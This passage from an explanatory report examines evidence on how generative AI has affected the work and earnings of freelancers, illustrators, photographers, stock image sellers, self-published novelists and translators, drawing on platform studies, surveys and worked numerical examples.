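| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

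So writing's share was still falling more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Graphic design's share changed little, which is somewhat reassuring given the fall in payroll jobs, but a steady share still means less work if the market is shrinking. The longer comparison also starts in early 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so it leaves out any fall that had already happened.

Of the 63 types of work in the study, 43 fit the simple explanation that clients hire fewer people for work they can do with ChatGPT and more for other work. The other 20 don't, because some gained share despite heavy use of ChatGPT and others lost share although few people used it for them. Other changes in what clients need must therefore matter too.

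Chin and colleagues also found that job posts involving AI offer budgets about 52 percent higher than other posts in the same line of work. Hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher, but freelancers hired by the hour worked 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days. A typical project might combine AI-generated video with editing and motion graphics. Freelancers who can do all of that may find plenty of work, but the study doesn't show how many illustrators or copywriters have switched to it. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the message that AI creates work for freelancers.

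Chin and colleagues cite research by Yiu and others showing that some exposed freelancers shift away from their old fields and bid for more valuable contracts, although specialised skills can hold them back. Such moves could make earlier estimates of the losses too low, because they spread some of the harm to the comparison group.

Using AI doesn't guarantee an income either. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* describes interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Sixteen said generative AI was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for people like them, including 13 of the 21 who used it. Among the 11 who worked in design and media, ten used AI and seven thought it was replacing work. One of them, Mostafizur Rahman, said a logo used to take three to five days and AI could now make one in 15 minutes or less. The sample is too small to show how common these experiences are.

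### How can wages hold steady while freelance demand falls?

The simplest reason is that the two kinds of data cover different people. Suppose an occupation has 70 employees who earn $60,000 each and 30 freelancers who earn $20,000 each. AI then takes a fifth of the freelance work and none of the employees' jobs:

| | Before AI | All freelancers stay | Six freelancers quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 70 at $60,000 | 70 at $60,000 | 70 at $60,000 |
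| Freelancers | 30 at $20,000 | 30 at $16,000 | 24 at $20,000 |
| Average in payroll data | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Average of everyone | $48,000 | $46,800 | $49,787 |

Payroll data would show no change in either case. If all the freelancers stayed, a household survey that includes them would show a 2.5 percent fall in average earnings, which a study with wide margins of error could easily miss. If six of them left the occupation, average earnings would rise by almost 4 percent, even though a fifth of the freelance work had gone.

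If artists were leaving their occupations, the losses would appear in employment figures instead. Makridis found some signs of weaker job growth in 2023 in artistic occupations exposed to generative AI, but they are too unstable to confirm that artists were leaving.

Employers can also hire fewer people without cutting the pay of existing staff. Leaving a junior post empty is easier than cutting salaries, which causes resentment. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) summarises American payroll evidence that fits this pattern. Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by around 6 percent between late 2022 and mid-2025, while older workers in the same occupations gained jobs and wages changed little. That evidence covers the whole workforce, but creative work may well follow the same pattern. The Dais'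 *The Art in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Canadian study, warns that AI work that is only adequate may reduce demand for freelancers and people starting out.

Palmedo and colleagues found something similar in film, publishing and broadcasting. In cities where employers advertised more jobs requiring AI skills, employment among workers aged 22 to 24 tended to be lower, and this link grew stronger after 2022. Their count of adverts covers the whole information sector, including telecoms and web search, so it is only a rough measure of creative employers' use of AI. If job losses fall mainly on people starting their careers, average pay can even rise, because they usually earn the least.

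Annual earnings can also stay level while hourly pay falls. A freelance illustrator who used to earn $24,000 from 800 hours of work might now need 1,000 hours to earn the same amount, because fees have fallen and she spends longer looking for clients. Her hourly pay would have dropped from $30 to $24. The longer hours of exposed artists in census data could partly reflect this, although they could also mean that artists had more work.

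## What has happened to illustrators, photographers and painters?

Generative models have taken some work from people who make images. On one large stock image platform, sales of images made without AI fell by 28 percent. In a 2026 British survey, 46 percent of illustrators said they had lost work to AI. But cheaper pictures also brought many new customers to a Chinese commissioning platform, where total revenue rose. British photographers reported both lost work and higher incomes. There is much less evidence about painters who sell originals.

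### Fewer uploads and less attention on Pixiv

Pixiv is the world's largest site for sharing art in the style of Japanese comics and animation, with more than 100 million registered users. Looking at pictures is free. Illustrators make money by attracting followers, some of whom pay a monthly subscription for extra work, commission a picture or buy a printed book.

On 3 October 2022, an American company released the NovelAI image generator, which was much better at anime-style images than earlier models and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, about 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4 percent of new comics. The model was less useful for comics because it couldn't reliably keep a character's hair and clothes the same from one panel to the next.

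Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used this difference to estimate the model's effect. They followed about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted on Pixiv before the launch. The two groups' uploads had moved in parallel until then. Over the next six months, illustrators uploaded 10.1 percent fewer works than if they had followed the comic artists' trend. If NovelAI discouraged some comic artists too, the true effect on illustrators was larger.

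The most active illustrators reduced their uploads the most. The top 1 percent, who had been uploading about 12 or more works a month, posted about 15 percent fewer. The less active half, who typically posted once a month or less, posted 7 percent more. Kim and colleagues tentatively suggest that AI may have helped less experienced artists with sketches and details.

Relative to comic artists of the same type, uploads fell by 14.3 percent among commercial illustrators, who usually linked to sites where they sold their work, such as Patreon, and by 9.4 percent among other illustrators. Commercial illustrators' uploads held up about 6 percent better than other illustrators' did, so the estimates don't quite show that people with money at stake retreated fastest. Their fall is larger because commercial comic artists increased their uploads by about 12 percent relative to other comic artists.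 AI images may explain why commercial illustrators' uploads didn't rise as much, but so may the revival of Japan's comic fairs after the pandemic, which gave comic artists more reason to advertise their books.

There is clearer evidence that illustrators lost attention. Pixiv users can bookmark pictures to save them to a personal collection, and illustrations received around 30 percent fewer new bookmarks a month relative to comics. The comparison is imperfect because the two had already begun to diverge in the two months before the launch. But bookmarks also fell most for pictures of characters from the games and series that attracted the most AI images. The estimates imply that bookmarks fell by about a fifth more for a series where monthly AI uploads equal 30 percent of the earlier output of illustrations than for one where they equal 10 percent. Uploads of illustrations fell by only about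 3 percent more, a difference that could be due to chance.

Fewer than 0.5 percent of established artists posted mainly AI-generated work after the launch, though this figure leaves out anyone who used AI only for sketches. People who joined Pixiv after the launch produced nearly 90 percent of its AI-generated content. Newcomers who made illustrations mainly with AI uploaded about 15 works a month, while established illustrators uploaded fewer than two. So the gains from faster production went mostly to new competitors. Some of the illustrators most exposed to this competition adapted by avoiding search tags that AI users favoured, or by drawing characters from more series.

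Uploads and bookmarks don't measure income. An illustrator might post less because she has more commissions, and losing bookmarks costs her money only if she also loses subscribers or clients. Only about 2 percent of the illustrators regularly linked to sites where they sold work, so most probably had little income from Pixiv to lose.

The data also end in March 2023. Image models have since become much better at keeping characters consistent, so working in comics no longer protects artists as much. Corrêa de Brito (2026) reports in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* that British comic artists have also lost work to AI, and that clients have hired some of them to redraw or refine AI images.

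### Are artists making less or hiding it?

An artist who fears that a company will train a model on her pictures may stop posting them but keep making as many as before. This seems to have happened on DeviantArt, another large art site. On 11 November 2022, it launched an image generator, DreamUp, and by default made every picture on the site available for training. It reversed the default two days later, but many artists closed their accounts or stopped posting that month.

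For *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin (2024) collected data on 6,835 artists whose work DeviantArt had featured. After the launch, digital artists who didn't use AI posted 21 percent fewer works a month, relative to artists who make objects by hand, such as jewellery, dolls and woodwork. Nearly 1,500 of the artists also posted on Instagram, where the digital artists didn't cut back. They appear to have kept working but posted less of their work on DeviantArt.

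Lin also describes two similar cases. Artists on LOFTER, a Chinese site, published 40 to 50 percent fewer works after the site introduced an image generator, and their output stayed lower after it removed the tool. On Unsplash, a free stock photography site, photographers cut their uploads by 40 percent after the company put their pictures in a dataset for training AI. According to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, Unsplash released the dataset in 2020, two years before image models came into wide use, so competition from AI images is unlikely to have caused the initial cut. The photographers seem to have objected to the training itself.

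Some of the fall in uploads on Pixiv may also come from artists hiding their work. But hiding can't easily explain why the pictures they did post received fewer bookmarks. Artists who hide their work also risk losing clients, who often find illustrators through the pictures they post.

DeviantArt's artists took up AI more readily than Pixiv's, but part of the gap comes from how the studies defined AI users. Lin counts 11 percent of DeviantArt's artists as AI users, including anyone who posted even one AI-labelled picture. Kim and colleagues counted Pixiv's artists only if more than half of their later posts were AI-generated. Established artists on DeviantArt who adopted AI posted 55 to 60 percent more works afterwards, though they didn't necessarily sell more.

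### What happened to sales of stock images?

Stock image platforms provide more direct evidence about income. Bloggers, journalists and businesses pay a subscription to use a set number of pictures. On the platform Goldberg and Lam studied, the seller gets a third of the net price of each picture. Prices don't vary between images, so a seller's income falls roughly in proportion to lost sales.

The platform announced in December 2022 that it would accept labelled AI images, except those of real brands, and the rule took effect six months later. Sellers of AI images could then enter the market for pictures of tennis balls, for example, but not the market for pictures of Starbucks. Goldberg and Lam compared 1,445 markets that were open to AI images with 395 that were not.

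The newest results come from Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*. These are the changes in markets open to AI, relative to the branded ones:

| | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active sellers | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

The 2025 version estimated a 39 percent rise in total sales and a 23 percent fall in sellers working without AI. Part of the revision to sales may come from how the change was converted to a percentage. Economists often estimate changes in logarithms, which are close to percentage changes only when they are small. The 39 percent was a change of 0.39 in the logarithm of sales, which is an increase of about 48 percent.

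For every 100 images that would have sold without the rule change, 182 sold with it. About 72 of those were made without AI and 110, or some 60 percent, were made with it. Nearly all the benefit went to the sellers of AI images, the platform and buyers, who had more images to choose from.

Sales of images made without AI fell by about as much as the number of people selling them, so average sales per remaining seller hardly changed. Those who stayed may still have lost sales, because they may have been selling more than the average to begin with. Goldberg told Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, that "the good ones stay and the bad ones leave". Suppose 100 sellers used to make 100 sales between them, and the 29 who left had each made half as many as the average. The other 71 would have made 85.5 of the sales, but they now make 72,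 a fall of 16 percent.

The study measures quality by predicting whether an image would sell, based on what sold before AI arrived. An original photographer with unusual subjects could score poorly, so the "bad ones" weren't necessarily bad artists.

The timing suggests that AI competition wasn't the only reason sellers left. In the 2025 results, the number of sellers working without AI fell by about 16 percent in the six months after the announcement, when the platform still had few AI images, and was down by 22 percent once the rule was in force. Their sales fell by 13 percent in the first six months and by 32 percent after that. Many sellers seem to have left in anticipation or protest, while most of the lost sales came later and look more like the result of competition.

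Sellers working without AI were slightly better protected in markets for pictures of people, where about 20 percent left, compared with 24 percent in other markets. The platform requires a signed release for any human likeness, which complicates selling AI-generated faces that might resemble real people. The 2026 version adds that images made without AI shifted towards niches, while AI images clustered around similar content.

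The exact figures are uncertain. The two kinds of market had similar trends before the rule change, but 82 percent of new images sold in branded markets, compared with 24 percent in the others. Some sellers may have moved into branded pictures to escape AI, which would make the losses elsewhere look too large. Goldberg and Lam could also see only whether an image had ever sold, not when, so they assumed that any image that sold did so in its first month.

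Other platforms have also taken in large numbers of AI images. By May 2025, Adobe Stock had about 313 million AI images and 342 million ordinary ones, according to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025). The AI images had accumulated in about three years, compared with about 20 for the ordinary images. These figures count images offered for sale, many of which may never sell.

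### Cheaper commissions in China

Results were very different on China's leading platform for commissioned art. The unexpected leak of an advanced image model made anime-style pictures much cheaper to produce, while other styles benefited less. Researchers compared anime-style pictures with other styles and reported that average prices fell by 64 percent, orders rose by 121 percent and revenue rose by 56 percent.

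These figures are consistent if they are changes in logarithms, which can be added (−0.64 + 1.21 = 0.57). In that case, prices fell by about 47 percent, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75 percent. The figures can't all be ordinary percentages, because a 64 percent fall in prices and a 121 percent rise in orders would have cut revenue by about a fifth.

On either reading, revenue rose even though prices fell, so demand must have been elastic. Faster tools can give artists more work when demand is elastic. Most of the growth came from individuals ordering inexpensive pictures for themselves, and much less came from companies. Artists who were already on the platform kept most of the market and gained the most.

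This is the best evidence so far that an image model can increase what illustrators earn as a group. But they also had to make many more pictures. If prices fell by 47 percent, an artist had to finish each picture in about half the time to keep her hourly pay the same. The platform's data also can't show how many people stopped commissioning artists because they could use the leaked model themselves.

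Established artists may have done better here than on the stock image platform because of how customers choose. Someone who types "tennis ball" into a search box probably doesn't care who made the picture, so a newcomer with an image model can compete immediately. But customers who commission a picture pick an artist first, and an artist with a good portfolio can use the model to serve more of them. If that is right, illustrators with a reputation have some protection in markets where buyers choose the artist. This explanation also suggests that the Chinese result won't apply well to publishing or advertising, where clients may not order many more pictures when prices fall.

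### What illustrators say about lost work

Researchers can survey illustrators about lost commissions and lower fees. But these surveys rely on artists to judge why a client stopped hiring them, and artists often can't know.

Of the 549 British illustrators who answered a survey by the Association of Illustrators in 2026, 46 percent said they had lost work because a client used generative AI instead. The figure for 2025 was 32 percent, according to *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 新京报. More than half of the 2026 respondents said their income from illustration had fallen in the past year, and 22 percent of those said it had fallen by more than half.

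Among respondents who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the cost, more than half put their loss at £2,500 or more over the past year, and almost a quarter put it at £10,000 or more. These are large sums in a profession where the median income from art is £12,500, according to the 2023 survey of British visual artists.

AI has also changed the work that illustrators still get. Clients had sent AI-generated images to 62 percent of the respondents as part of a brief, and had asked 36 percent to copy, alter or redraw an AI image. Some 31 percent had faced pressure to accept lower fees, and 27 percent demands for faster delivery. The 46 percent figure may leave out illustrators who are paid less to redraw a generated image, because they haven't lost the commission.

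The figure probably overstates the share of all British illustrators who have lost commissions, because those who had lost work had more reason to take part. In its call for responses, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the Association mentioned "reduced fees, shorter deadlines" and other harms, and said it was important for decision-makers to understand what was happening.

A change in who answered the survey could also account for some of the 14-point rise since 2025, though probably not all of it. Among respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60 percent had lost work to AI, compared with 36 percent of the rest. The overall figure of 46 percent implies that about 42 percent of respondents placed themselves in such a group. If only 20 percent had, the overall figure would have been about 41 percent. The Association also warned in its report against blaming AI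 for all of illustrators' difficulties, since the economy was weak and clients had been cutting creative budgets for years.

German illustrators report a similar trend. In Illustratoren Organisation's *Berufssituation Illustrator:innen 2025* (2025), 63 percent of 856 illustrators said they felt the effects of AI image generators, up from 23 percent in 2023. Nearly all respondents belonged to the organisation, which represents illustrators. The effects did not necessarily include lost income, and more than half had raised their hourly rates or planned to. But 58 percent wanted more illustration work, and the most common obstacle was a shortage of commissions. As on Pixiv, few had adopted image models. Only 7 percent used AI to generate images, and none used it for most of their finished work.

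The Japanese figures are lower, perhaps because the questions were about income rather than any lost job. In March and April 2026, the newspaper Nikkei and Japan's Freelance Association surveyed about 300 illustrators, designers and other visual creators. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*, 22 percent said generative AI had reduced their income in the past year, 9 percent said it had increased it and 49 percent reported no change. About 4 percent of all respondents, a fifth of those who lost income, said their sales had fallen by half or more. Another 6 percent had decided to give up creative work or were considering it. Some buyers still insist on human work, as 24 percent said clients wanted proof they hadn't used AI.

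Another Japanese survey, by the Freelance League of Japan, covered a broader range of creative workers, including manga artists. About 12 percent had lost income because of AI, according to *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* (2026). That article is only a brief summary, so the Nikkei survey is the better guide.

Surveys are also hard to compare because they define artists so differently. One survey of 378 verified professional artists was open to anyone who had earned any income from visual art, including illustrators, videographers and tattoo artists. AI can affect these groups differently, since a client can replace an illustrator's picture with a generated one but still needs someone to do a tattoo.

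These surveys make it very likely that a substantial minority of illustrators have lost some work to AI, and that the share has grown. They are much weaker evidence of how large the average loss is. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) describes a worldwide survey of 1,500 illustrators in which income growth was slowing, a milder result than the falls most British respondents reported.

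### Photographers

Photographers report even more lost work than illustrators, but not lower incomes. In January 2026, the Association of Photographers, a British professional body, surveyed its roughly 3,000 members. About 600 responded, which is a high rate for a survey of artists. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that 58 percent of respondents said they had lost work to generative AI. Respondents' income had risen by 10 percent in a year, even though commissions were falling.

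Both results could be accurate. A photographer who loses two product shoots to AI can still earn more overall if her other clients pay better. The Association's members, who include famous photographers such as David Bailey, may also be more established than most photographers. Those who have gone out of business have probably left the Association, so their lost income wouldn't appear in the survey.

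PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* reports that the share of photographers who had lost work was the same as in 2025, but their average reported loss had more than doubled. AI may be taking more work from the same kinds of photographers without affecting many others. Generated images can replace some advertising and product photographs, but a couple can't use them as a record of their wedding. The average could also have risen because a few photographers lost very large contracts.

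PhotoWorkout also notes that the photographers' and illustrators' associations had published a report with three other organisations to lobby Parliament over AI. Members who supported the campaign may have been more likely to answer. They also had a reason to emphasise their losses, so the reported rise in income is more credible.

Like the artists on DeviantArt, many photographers seem to be hiding their work. The survey found a 46 percent drop in the number of photographs members displayed on their websites. The Association thinks this is mostly because members worry that AI companies will copy the pictures without permission.

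### Painters who sell originals

None of these studies follows sales of original paintings. Painters who live off such sales have some protection, because their buyers get a physical object made by a particular person, which an image model can't supply. Lin uses makers of handmade objects as the comparison group for a similar reason. That choice assumes image models had little effect on those makers, so the study can't show that they lost nothing.

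Painters could lose income indirectly, since few can live on sales of their paintings alone. Those who support themselves with illustration or graphic design face the same competition as other illustrators and designers, and may have to spend less time painting as a result. Painters who sell prints or license their pictures for cards and calendars also compete with generated images. A hotel that wants inexpensive pictures for 50 bedrooms, for example, might be content with AI-made prints.

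If many illustrators switch to painting, painters could face more competition for a limited number of buyers and gallery places, even if nobody wants an AI-made painting. Creative Boom interviewed several illustrators who were short of work. One of them, Rachael Presky, had begun moving towards fine art, which she found "human-focused and enjoyable". Others had taken a full-time design job or started teaching. A few interviews can't show whether many illustrators are making the same choice as Presky.

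Federal earnings data are little help, since they group painters with illustrators. Sales records from galleries and art fairs would be more useful. If AI-made prints are displacing paintings, sales of inexpensive decorative paintings should have fallen since 2022 relative to sales of ceramics or sculpture at similar prices. This comparison would remove much of the effect of the wider economy, because a household short of money is likely to cut back on all three.

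## What has happened to writers and translators?

The number of new e-books on Amazon nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and more than half of the 2025 releases seem to contain AI-written text. Authors who were already publishing haven't reduced their output, but self-published novels written without AI now earn less per book in most genres. Translators have competed with machine translation for much longer, and their pay began to fall relative to other workers' around 2010. Hollywood screenwriters have also lost income, though mostly for reasons other than AI.

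### Where the extra books came from

Amazon sells more than two-thirds of the world's e-books and lets anyone publish one without an editor's approval. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, used its search pages to count the English-language e-books released there from 2020 to 2025, about ten million in all. They then ran the first 1,000 words of some 48,000 randomly chosen books through an AI detector. Applying the detected shares to each year's total gives these approximate figures:

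| Year | New e-books | With AI text | Without AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | almost none | 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 0.41 million | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 0.62 million | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 1.62 million | 1.45 million |

AI books account for about nine-tenths of the growth since 2022. The number of other books rose by 13 percent.

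Releases grew fastest in practical nonfiction. The busiest month for travel books in 2025 had nine times as many releases as the busiest month in 2022. By the same measure, releases rose fivefold in self-help, threefold in romance and only 30 percent in Amazon's general category of literature and fiction.

At first, the surge in new books was barely visible outside Amazon. Reimers and Waldfogel note that the number of new books with an ISBN, the code publishers use to identify a book, fell between 2023 and 2024. But the number of self-published American titles with an ISBN rose by 39 percent in 2025, to more than 3.5 million, according to figures cited in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues.

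Newcomers are much more likely than established authors to use AI. In the eight small categories where Reimers and Waldfogel tracked authors, more than 40 percent of the books by people who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10 percent of books by authors who started earlier.

Some of the newcomers publish very quickly. Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing* describes Bill Johns, who has put 445 ChatGPT-written books on sale, some of which have never sold a copy. Another author, Coral Hart, published 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a year and reportedly sold about 50,000 copies, an average of 250 per novel.

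### How reliable is the detector?

Both of the main studies of the book market use a detector made by Pangram Labs, so a systematic fault in it would affect both. Two of Reimers and Waldfogel's results suggest that the detector is reliable. It found almost no AI text in books from 2020 to 2022, when hardly anyone could have written a book with a language model, so it rarely mistakes human prose for AI. The share of AI books it found in later years was also close to the share expected if AI accounted for all the growth in releases.

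A test of a novel's first 1,000 words could still miss a good deal of AI text, since a book with a human opening and a generated middle would pass. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this by scanning whole novels, passage by passage. They put each book in one of three groups: no AI text, light AI text (up to 25 percent of passages flagged) and substantial AI text (more than 25 percent).

However, the detector is more likely to make a mistake somewhere in a whole novel than in a single passage, and one flagged passage is enough to take a book out of the no-AI group. In tests, the detector wrongly flagged 0.04 percent of human texts, or one in 2,500. If it checked 200 passages in each novel and made independent errors at that rate, it would flag at least one passage in about 8 percent of entirely human novels, which would put them in the light group. A human novel would need more than 50 errors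 to be placed in the substantial group, which is very unlikely unless the detector consistently misreads that author's style. The figures for substantial AI text are therefore more reliable than the division between light and none.

### Do people read AI-written books?

Most AI-written books have very few readers. Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so Reimers and Waldfogel counted how many readers had rated each book. Books without AI text averaged 83 ratings, compared with six for AI books. Part of the gap is because AI books are newer, but they still received 61 percent fewer ratings after adjusting for age and category.

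Ratings are an imperfect substitute for sales. In an older set of e-books with sales estimates, the correlation between ratings and estimated sales was about 0.6 after seven months. Readers might also be less inclined to rate AI books, but those books had worse sales ranks too, so a reluctance to rate them doesn't explain the whole gap.

Much of the gap exists because authors who took up AI had mostly been less popular to begin with. In the sample that followed individual authors, AI books had 78 to 89 percent fewer ratings than other books, depending on the year. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the difference shrank to between 29 and 35 percent.

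A novelist whose AI-assisted books each attract a third fewer readers would need to publish 50 percent more books to reach as many readers as before. A language model may make that quite easy. Chakrabarty and colleagues found 385 pen names that kept releasing books with substantial AI text after their first such book, and about three-quarters of them published more books a month than they had before that first book.

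Readers gain something from the extra books. Economists measure this gain as consumer surplus, the value buyers get from a good beyond what they pay for it. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus from new e-books by 0.4 percent in 2023, 3.3 percent in 2024 and 7.2 percent in 2025, which is small for such a large increase in the number of books. In categories where releases grew faster, the improvement was among lower-ranked books, with no measurable change in the 200 most-used new books each month. Middling authors therefore probably face more of the new competition than stars do.

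The estimated gain has varied with the method. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) summarises an earlier version of the study, which put the gain at about 5 percent for 2023 to 2025 as a whole and 10 percent at the late-2025 rate of releases. That version compared all new books before and after language models arrived. The later version compares each year's full list with the same list minus its AI books. This isolates AI's effect more directly, but it assumes that human authors would have written the same books without AI.

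The later estimates also contain some information about human authors. The model uses a number, σ, between 0 and 1, for how readily readers swap one new e-book for another, as opposed to an older book or something else entirely. If AI books get a share a of the use of new e-books, and new e-books are a small part of what people could buy, the model gives approximately:

**Gain in consumer surplus = (1 − a)^−(1 − σ) − 1**

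**Human-written books' use, relative to a world without AI books = (1 − a)^σ**

Reimers and Waldfogel set σ at 0.443. With a gain of 7.2 percent, the first equation gives a value of about 12 percent for a in 2025. The second then implies that human-written books were used about 5 percent less than they would have been without AI competition. At the other values of σ they tried, 0.25 and 0.75, the loss is about 3 and 9 percent. These losses depend on an assumption, based on earlier research, about how readers choose, and nobody has observed them directly. Still, they show that the study's mostly positive conclusions are consistent with a modest loss to human authors.

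### Do human-written novels earn less?

Losses could be larger in genre fiction, such as romance, crime and fantasy, because many readers want a familiar kind of story and get through a lot of them. Chakrabarty and colleagues took a random sample of 14,419 novels, nearly all self-published, that came out between January 2023 and March 2026. They matched these to daily Amazon sales data from one of the five largest publishers and left out books that had hardly sold at all. The table covers each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale:

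| | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI text | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Light AI text | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Substantial AI text | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

AI is less common in this sample than among all 2025 releases because the sample leaves out practical nonfiction and books that nobody buys, and because it includes 2023, when few authors used AI. By the second quarter of 2026, novels with substantial AI text accounted for about 20 percent of sales. A few have been big hits, including one that sold 80,431 copies in a year and brought in $643,000 before Amazon's cut.

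In the study, the cumulative number of novels released since January 2023 grew 38-fold between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026. The number selling in a given quarter grew 19-fold, while quarterly revenue grew only ninefold. The cumulative total would have grown 13-fold over those 13 quarters even if authors had released the same number every quarter. An average later quarter had about three times as many releases as the first, which is still a large increase and resembles the rise that Reimers and Waldfogel found across Amazon.

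The late start distorts revenue per book as well. The number of novels selling rose 19-fold while revenue rose ninefold, so revenue per selling novel fell by about 54 percent. A similar fall could occur without AI or any change in how well each novel sells. If authors release 100 novels every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $400 in every quarter after that, the average novel on sale earns $1,000 in the first quarter. By the thirteenth, 1,200 of the 1,300 novels on sale are older ones, and the average has dropped 55 percent to $446.

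Chakrabarty and colleagues' other comparison doesn't have this problem, because it measures every book's revenue over a launch period of the same length. In seven of eight genres, novels without AI text released in 2025 earned less on average than those released in 2023. This is the best evidence that human authors are earning less per book. Weak AI books can't have dragged down the average, because the comparison excludes them.

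But the comparison has no control group, so other changes between 2023 and 2025 could have caused the fall. Readers may have had less to spend, or a boom in romance may have passed its peak. The timing also weakens the case that AI was the cause, because revenue per book rose in 2024, when AI novels were already spreading, and fell only afterwards.

The eighth genre, which combines fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, is the closest thing to a control group. AI text arrived there last and was least common, and revenue per human-written novel rose by 35 percent. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that this makes a market-wide slump an unlikely explanation. The contrast points towards AI, but a single genre can boom for unrelated reasons. The sample also starts small, with only about 375 novels across all eight genres in the first quarter of 2023, so one bestseller could noticeably change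 a genre's average.

Changes in who avoids AI could also affect the group averages. If a successful novelist has a chatbot rewrite one chapter of her next book, that book is counted in the light-use group, and average revenue in the no-AI group falls even though she has lost no readers.

Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, may make the competition worse because it pays authors from a shared fund, much as streaming services pay musicians. Human-written books' lead over AI books in share of sales was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more novels are on the service. But the comparison covers so few genres that other differences between them could explain this.

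Together, the figures make it likely that self-published novelists are earning less per book and that AI is part of the reason, but they can't show how much of any decline is due to AI.

### How can authors publish more while each book earns less?

Reimers and Waldfogel found no sign that AI had driven out established authors. They followed people who first published between 2010 and 2022, in categories ranging from fantasy to world history. Adjusted for the usual changes in output over a career, the number of books these authors released was flat until mid-2023 and rose from 2024. The newest revision, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, adds that these authors' output of books without AI text was stable, so the increase came from books containing AI text.

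This is different from what happened on art sites and stock image platforms, where human output fell. But a count of books says little about income, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 novelists each publish two novels a year and readers spend $600,000 on them. Newcomers then release 100 AI novels, which take 12 percent of the spending, and the novelists respond by writing a little more:

| | Before | After |
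|---|---|---|
| Novels by the 100 novelists | 200 | 220 |
| Readers' spending on those novels | $600,000 | $528,000 |
| Revenue per novel | $3,000 | $2,400 |
| Revenue per novelist | $6,000 | $5,280 |

Output rises by 10 percent, revenue per novel falls by 20 percent and each novelist brings in 12 percent less.

Authors might keep publishing for several reasons even as their books earn less. A novelist who published a book in 2025 may have begun it in 2022. Some authors write more because they need to make up the lost income. Many never earned much from writing, so losing a tenth of that income may not change their plans.

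The two studies conflict more directly about human-written books. Reimers and Waldfogel found that use of the average human-written book had stayed roughly level, while Chakrabarty and colleagues found that revenue had fallen. Both could be right, because they cover different books and calculate averages differently. Reimers and Waldfogel average the logarithm of ratings, so a doubling counts equally for an obscure book and a bestseller. Chakrabarty and colleagues average dollars, most of which come from popular books. If popular novels lost sales while obscure ones held steady, the dollar average would fall much more than the logarithmic one.

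Royalty statements from the same authors before and after 2022 would be a better test. Researchers could compare authors in genres with a lot of AI text to those who write comics and graphic novels, which had the lowest share of AI text among Amazon's 30 categories.

### Novelists' other work, and the Anthropic settlement

Neither study covers much of what established novelists earn, such as advances from traditional publishers or fees for other writing. In 2025, Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge surveyed 258 published novelists in Britain. About 39 percent said generative AI had already reduced their income, and 85 percent expected it to do so. Part of the reported loss was income from other jobs that supported their fiction. That fits the evidence from freelance platforms, where demand for routine writing has fallen sharply. But the survey has the same weaknesses as the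 surveys of illustrators.

Some authors will get money from Anthropic, which agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate websites. The settlement received final approval in July 2026 and covers roughly 500,000 books, or about $3,000 per book before legal fees. Authors often have to share that with their publishers. A novelist with one eligible book who splits the money equally would get less than $1,500. If competition from AI costs her $500 a year in royalties, the payment would cover less than three years of losses. It compensates her for past copying but gives her no share of what Anthropic later earns from its models.

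The settlement may have encouraged more American writers to organise. According to the Authors Guild's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a record 756 people joined in September 2025. About a fifth of the Guild's 17,500 members joined that year, which will make its future surveys of members' earnings harder to compare with past ones.

A lasting income would have to come from licences, and AI companies have less reason to buy them if courts let them train on books for free. In a 2025 case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria suggested that the lawfulness of training could depend on whether it dilutes the market for books, but he found that the authors suing had offered no evidence that it does. Chakrabarty and colleagues present their study partly as evidence of this dilution.

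They also looked for phrases of five or more words that appear in only a handful of existing books and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. Such phrases made up about 42 percent of the text in bestselling novels with substantial AI text, 37 percent in bestselling self-published novels without it, and 19 percent in fiction that had won or been nominated for major prizes. This overlap doesn't prove that a model copied any particular book, and the gap between AI and human bestsellers is fairly small.

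### Translators

Translators began losing work to machine translation long before ChatGPT. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) examines what happened after Google released its Translate app in 2010. Translator employment declined in the parts of the United States where people used the app more, and demand for foreign language skills fell in other occupations too.

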